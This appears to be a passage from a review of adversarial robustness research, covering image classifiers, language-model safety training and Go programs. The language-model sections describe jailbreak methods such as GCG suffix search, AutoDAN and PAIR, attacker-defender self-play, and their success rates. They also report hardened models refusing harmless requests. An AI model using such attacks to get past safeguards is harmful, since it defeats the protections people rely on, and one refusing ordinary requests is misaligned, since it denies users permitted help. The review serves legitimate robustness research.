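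With random labels, some of the accuracy may come from features that people do use. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Half of the images labelled "cat" are cats, whose value rises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose value rises to −0.9. The feature therefore averages 0.1 across images labelled "cat" and −0.1 across those labelled "dog", and a network can learn its correct meaning from this small difference. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this effect could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. It cannot explain the result with fixed labels, because all the images labelled "cat" would then be dogs with a value of −0.9.

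Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn even from unaltered, completely mislabelled images, and described the experiments with attacked images as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the comparison in *Discussion and Author Responses*. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a second network trained on that label can learn the same association. They argue that this supports their hypothesis, since the second network could do well on new images only if the errors reflected useful features.

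### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

Not every adversarial example contains useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fools one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random weights, still give the correct label. The attack lowers the following loss:

loss of the target network on the wrong label + average loss of the other networks on the correct label

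Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels, moving each class to the next one in the list. In the table, the last two columns describe a new network trained on the altered images. It gives the correct labels if it has learned from the attacks, and the shifted labels if it has learned from the visible objects:

| Attack | Success on the target | Transfer to a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
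|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack almost always fooled its target, but it hardly transferred, and the new network learned nothing useful from it. Even with PGD, the new network learned more from the visible objects than from the alterations under the ℓ∞ attack, and slightly more from the alterations under the ℓ2 attack. How much a network relies on non-robust features therefore depends on how the researchers make the images.

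Adversarial examples can also arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple linear classifier can solve this problem and resist very large changes to the pixels. The network was also robust after one pass through the data, but further training made it memorise the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then fooled it on almost every test image.

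Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They claim that removing bugs will not be enough as long as networks also learn useful but fragile features. Nakkiran's experiments do not refute that claim, but the title of the original paper is too strong.

The usefulness of these features is also debatable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes judging usefulness across several kinds of training, not only in the supervised classification that Ilyas and colleagues studied. A pattern that helps only one kind of training may be more of a shortcut than a real property of the objects.

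### What the gradients look like

Researchers can display the gradient of the loss with respect to an image as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues observed that adversarially trained networks produce pictures that look more meaningful than those from standard networks and tend to resemble the objects people see.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with a model in which each class follows a normal distribution. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the class averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The classes differ mostly in the first number, but the second is much less noisy. The best standard classifier weights each number by its average in the first class divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second number, about 79 degrees away from the line that joins the two class averages.

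Training against an ℓ2 attacker has the effect of replacing each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. If λ is 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The gradient is now only about 35 degrees from the line between the classes, so following it changes an image more directly from one class into the other. On photographs, such a change would be easier for people to recognise.

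### Attacks on robust networks can fool people

If robust networks share more features with people, attacks on them should affect people more. Elsayed and colleagues attacked networks with standard training, and the resulting images misled people only when shown very briefly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo later attacked robust networks, in 2023. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the 2023 study found that small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs could mislead people who had more time to look, and that attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on standard ones.

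Bartoldson and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people labelled the attacked versions of these images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure.

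People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so roughly 300 to 400 of the 954 errors that an average person made would have happened without the attack. People probably made these errors because many CIFAR-10 photographs are small and unclear.

Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid images directly. They added GPT-4, a language model that can read images, as a fourth judge. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

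The test had only three participants, all members of the research team who knew the dataset and knew that the images had been attacked. Testing a larger group of outsiders might produce a noticeably different figure, although accuracy fell by at least 21% for each of the three.

### What would 100% robust accuracy mean?

A classifier with 100% robust accuracy would have to label the altered horse a horse, even though people see a dog. This is possible in principle because the image is still within the budget's allowed distance of the original photograph. But people would consider that label wrong, and such an image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. A budget of 8/255 is evidently too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

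A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore have a robust accuracy below 100%, and at most 92.7% if the 727 images are invalid. The true limit may be lower, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fooled a network rather than people. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues also levels off near 90%, but both figures are too uncertain for their closeness to mean much.

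Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark. This raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, they looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong, so the correction could only raise its score. Attacks on another network would produce different images, and people would have to check those too.

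### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Attacks limited to small perturbations test a classifier only on images close to real photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested images further from photographs, using controversial stimuli, which are designed to make two classifiers disagree. They used four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L.

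For each pair of classifiers, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched for an image that one classifier would confidently call a lion and the other a race car. Changing pixels directly tends to produce images that people can't recognise. The researchers therefore used BigGAN, a network that generates photographs, and changed only its input. A search method that needs no gradients tried many inputs and lowered this loss:

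−ln(probability of class A from classifier 1) − ln(probability of class B from classifier 2)

The experiment used 1,008 images, covering eight classes and six pairs of classifiers. Sixty people each judged 168 images. For each one, they chose between two classes and said how certain they were, so every image received ten judgements.

Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to expose it. People chose the same answer as the majority of others who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply too ambiguous. Even when people said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time. On a measure that also accounted for confidence, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L weakly matched people, but the other two classifiers did not.

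The researchers chose images on which the two classifiers being compared give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The four results must therefore average about 50%, however good or bad the classifiers are, but individual results could have been far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with realistic variation between individuals, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would have pushed the others well below 50%. The actual results were all close to 50%, so none of the four classifiers was much closer to human judgement than the others.

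The search also targeted the most confident disagreements, so the results are weak evidence of how often these classifiers disagree with people on ordinary photographs. When Reznik and colleagues tested each classifier on images designed for the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the failure was therefore specific to the classifier under attack. People may have individual weaknesses of the same kind, but it is harder to search for images that fool a particular person than for images that fool a network.

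Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used in the search, provide a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These images are still unusually difficult for robust classifiers, because two such classifiers disagree on every one of them. Among the 17, those more robust to PGD did not agree with people more often.

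None of these 21 classifiers had standard training, so the study can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to people. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020) is more relevant. It used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images designed to make a robust network and a standard one disagree, and people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training can thus improve the match with human judgement but still leave it poor, because its loss constrains the classifier's labels only within a small distance of the training images.

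### How many images does a network call a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied everything a network would accept as a member of a class, including images that mean nothing to people. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. After repeating this many times, they measured in how many directions the resulting images varied:

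dimension = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

Each v is the variance of the images along one direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the dimension is 10. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images of one class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Another method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

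Salvatore and colleagues propose that this difference explains adversarial examples. If the images a network calls cats extend in almost every direction, a picture of a dog is bound to be close to some of them. They illustrate the idea with a class shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the class is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

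where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a class with few dimensions to about 50 for one that uses them all. That is still far more than an attack needs, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The simple model shows the direction of the effect but does not account for its size.

The prediction held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension fell, and random noise had to change more before the network assigned it to a given class. The most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the search sometimes turned noise into a recognisable horse, dog or deer, classes with dimensions between 80 and 140. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced only unrecognisable images. On ImageNet, the dimension also fell as robustness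 rose.

This correlation doesn't show that a high dimension causes vulnerability, because adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The two measurements are also connected. The search starts from noise, which varies equally in all directions. A standard network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so its images remain almost pure noise and their dimension must be close to 3,072. The network is also vulnerable to attack because such small changes can alter its answer.

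The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. When standard networks classify a test image correctly, they often give the class a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give it 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore excludes many more images for a robust network, possibly including most real photographs of the class.

The comparison with people is indirect too. Salvatore and colleagues measured only photographs, but people would also recognize a cat in drawings and very noisy pictures. Researchers could test the group's explanation by training a network to have a lower dimension, without showing it any attacks, and measuring whether it becomes more robust.

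## Does the method work for text and game-playing systems?

Adversarial training also makes language models and Go programs more resistant to attack, mainly to attacks like those used in training. Newly trained attackers still defeat the hardened Go programs, and some hardened language models refuse harmless requests. Text needs different attacks than images do, because an attacker can't change a word as slightly as a pixel.

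### What changes when inputs are words

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can raise a colour value in an image by 1/255, but in text he has to replace, insert or append whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ different strings of ten tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which ones to try.

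No simple norm measures how much an edit changes the meaning of a text. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete paraphrase can leave its meaning intact. Limiting an image to small pixel changes usually guarantees that the original label still fits, but for text, a person or another model often has to check that it does.

Attacks on chatbots also have a different aim, which is to get an answer to a harmful request that the model should refuse. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get such an answer. A model that refused everything would have a rate of zero, so they also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests, much as they measure clean accuracy for a classifier.

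### Attacking the word vectors

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to train five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each harmful request x, the attack takes ten steps to find a change δ to the vectors that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely. Depending on the model, each vector can move by 5% to 30% of the average vector's length. Training then lowers a weighted sum of three terms:

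−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The first term makes a refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. This method is called CAT. A variant, CAPO, drops the third term and instead compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model, which discourages large changes in behaviour.

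An earlier method, R2D2, searches for real tokens to append. It needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for one attack update, while CAT and CAPO need 20 for a whole attack. Over a full training run, R2D2 took about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT, partly because its run was longer and used larger batches. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also explains that attacking vectors avoids the excessive computation of searching for attack texts.

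The altered vectors need not match any real words, so Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models with text attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens to append, AutoDAN evolves whole prompts, and PAIR has another language model revise the request repeatedly. The first three result columns give attack success rates:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
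| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

Each figure comes from only 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points. Two entries are doubtful, because the paper's text gives 40% for PAIR against R2D2 and because 99% is impossible with 40 requests.

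The gain depended on the attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini without them, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points. But no geometric argument guarantees that protection against vector attacks will carry over to text. Replacing a word usually moves its vector much further than the budget allows, and appending a string adds vectors that were absent in training. The protection can also be narrow, as PAIR's 77.5% success rate against Mistral shows. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under vector attacks and under GCG, but the published p-value implies that they compared only four models.

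The last column shows how training can go wrong. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite wording made it answer some harmful requests too. The requests it was trained on were mostly commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse anything phrased that way. Standard tests of knowledge usually leave out the formatting that marks a chat, so they missed the problem. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 questions from such tests into chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308, and their own version of Zephyr refused 217.

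### Attacks written by people

People can write attacks that keep the intended meaning, so no norm is needed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model added one sentence to each short story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject every added sentence in which a character was injured.

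They hardened the classifier in three rounds, each time adding attempted attacks that it had accepted, with labels from human readers:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, of which the readers judged 46% to contain an injury.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased earlier attacks to produce 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote 4,904 texts with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

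The total number of training texts stayed at 166,210, so the later classifiers were not trained on more data. After all three rounds, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure with the tool rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant, although only one researcher judged this, rating ten texts per classifier.

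Thousands of hand-made examples doubled the time an attacker needed, a modest gain. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most attacks used weaknesses that had been there from the start. Members of the research team used different search strategies from the contractors and found more blatant failures.

Performance on ordinary text did not change measurably. Every version missed only two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations, mainly because a strict threshold rejected any sentence scoring above about 0.2%. The filter also discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences. The generator could try again, and people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, but a chatbot has less freedom to discard good answers.

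Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker. They had no automatic way to tell whether a text described an injury, so they rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The model often produced harmless texts that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its output became less varied.

### Larger models and more computation

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how adversarial training changes with model size. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. In each round of training, they attacked 200 examples with GCG, added the resulting texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and ordinary data.

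Without adversarial training, larger models were not always harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was more vulnerable than another that had about a fiftieth as many weights. Five rounds of adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes.

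Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each example takes more computation to process. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attacker inserted the string slightly before the end of the text instead of at the end. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning, so the protection depended partly on where the attacks had appeared in training.

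Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' spending. The computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate roughly follows

attack computation = C × (computation spent on adversarial training)^s

In the spam test, s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation would force the attacker to use only 1.41 times as much as before. If both sides doubled their computation, the attacker would gain an advantage.

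However, C rises with model size. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it. That is an extrapolation, since the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested. The comparison also leaves out the number of attacks, which matters because this attacker has to search again for each text, while the defender trains the model once.

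*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a later study of chatbots, compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. It finds that larger models take more computation to attack but are not correspondingly more robust. These models had ordinary safety training, so the result does not contradict Howe and colleagues' findings about adversarial training.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

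Since 2025, several groups have trained an attacking language model together with the defender. The design resembles the two-network games used for images, but the attacker writes text and a third model judges the outcome.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both roles. Each round works as follows:

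1. The attacker receives a harmful or a harmless request, in equal numbers, and rewrites it. It tries to disguise harmful requests and to make harmless ones look suspicious.
2. The defender answers the rewritten request.
3. The judge decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it was a refusal.
4. The defender earns a reward for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, plus a reward for preserving the nature of the original request.

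The harmless requests are there to stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Each role also writes reasoning that the other cannot see.

Liu and colleagues proved that if neither side can improve by changing its strategy, the defender's answers are safe for every prompt. The defender can always get a reward of at least zero by giving a plain refusal. If some prompt produced a negative reward, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. But "safe" means safe according to the judge, and nothing guarantees that training reaches this balance.

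The table gives results before and after training, as percentages:

| Model | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 5.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 0.8 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 1.6 → 6.4 | 7.6 → 5.1 |

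After training, the models refused more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which imitate attacks, but refusals on XSTest fell slightly. Private reasoning made a large difference for Llama, which refused 47.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests when trained without it. Latent adversarial training, a rival method that attacks a model's internal signals, did far worse on harmless requests in Liu and colleagues' comparison. It almost eliminated harmful answers, but Llama then refused 99.6% of harmless XSTest requests.

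Training the 14-billion-weight Qwen model on a fixed set of attacks, without a learning attacker, achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement. It lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 50.5%, and the model refused only 1.2% of the benchmark's harmless requests. The training prompts also came from WildJailbreak, which makes that test easier than an unfamiliar one. Against an attacker that plans over several turns of conversation, the same model's failure rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

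Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both main features of this design. They use separate models for the attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe as a defender. They also reject giving the two models exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker instead earns a reward when the defender answers a harmful request or declines a harmless one. The judge compares two answers at a time, which language models do more reliably than assigning scores. They report a defender that is both more helpful and harder to attack.

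Later methods vary the same design. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps opposite rewards for attacker and defender, and bases them on a judge's safety score from 1 to 5. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes one side while the other learns, and uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. In *DACE* (2026), the attacker also makes harmless requests look suspicious to reduce unnecessary refusals.

A defender learns little from an attacker that keeps using the same tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. When the defender also learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Their explanation is that the attacker is no longer rewarded for a tactic once the defender has learned to resist it.

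*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports a less favourable case. Late in training, 83% to 88% of the attacks shared the same opening when the defender was learning, and 80% to 92% when it was frozen. The attacks succeeded about equally often either way. The defender had learned to prefer the right answers in its most recent training examples, but this did not stop the attacker. It refused at most one more of 56 harmless prompts than before. Each update was only about 12 optimisation steps, so a defender that changes faster might have forced more variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) proposes tracking the loss of variety by comparing the attacks with those of the untrained attacker.

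### Go programs and newly trained attackers

Go lacks several of the difficulties of text. The rules define every legal move, the winner is clear, and the best programs play far better than people. Even so, researchers in an earlier study had trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. People can easily learn to avoid this "cyclic" attack.

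Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already put the first in place by adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the program learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the updated program. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, in case the usual convolutional network caused the vulnerability.

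They then trained new attackers against the finished programs. The attackers could query a program's network but couldn't see its weights. "Search" in the table is the number of search steps the program runs before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play:

| Defence | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | New, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained, cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
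| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained, cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New, cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained, cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against the attackers they were built to stop. The program with added positions never lost to the original attacker, and in the nine-round experiment each new version soon won over 95% of its games against the previous attacker. But the new attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. More search helped defend against that attacker, but helped much less against the ninth attacker.

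A defender trained against only one attacker learns to beat that attacker, which is weak evidence that it can beat others. Even training against nine attackers was not enough, probably because each attacker started from the one before and all used cyclic attacks. The attacks varied in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person would see these as versions of one trick, but the program did not generalise from one to the next.

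A learned attacker for images has the same limit, since it can miss whole kinds of harmful change. Tseng and colleagues think that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks is the main obstacle, since training the attackers in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.
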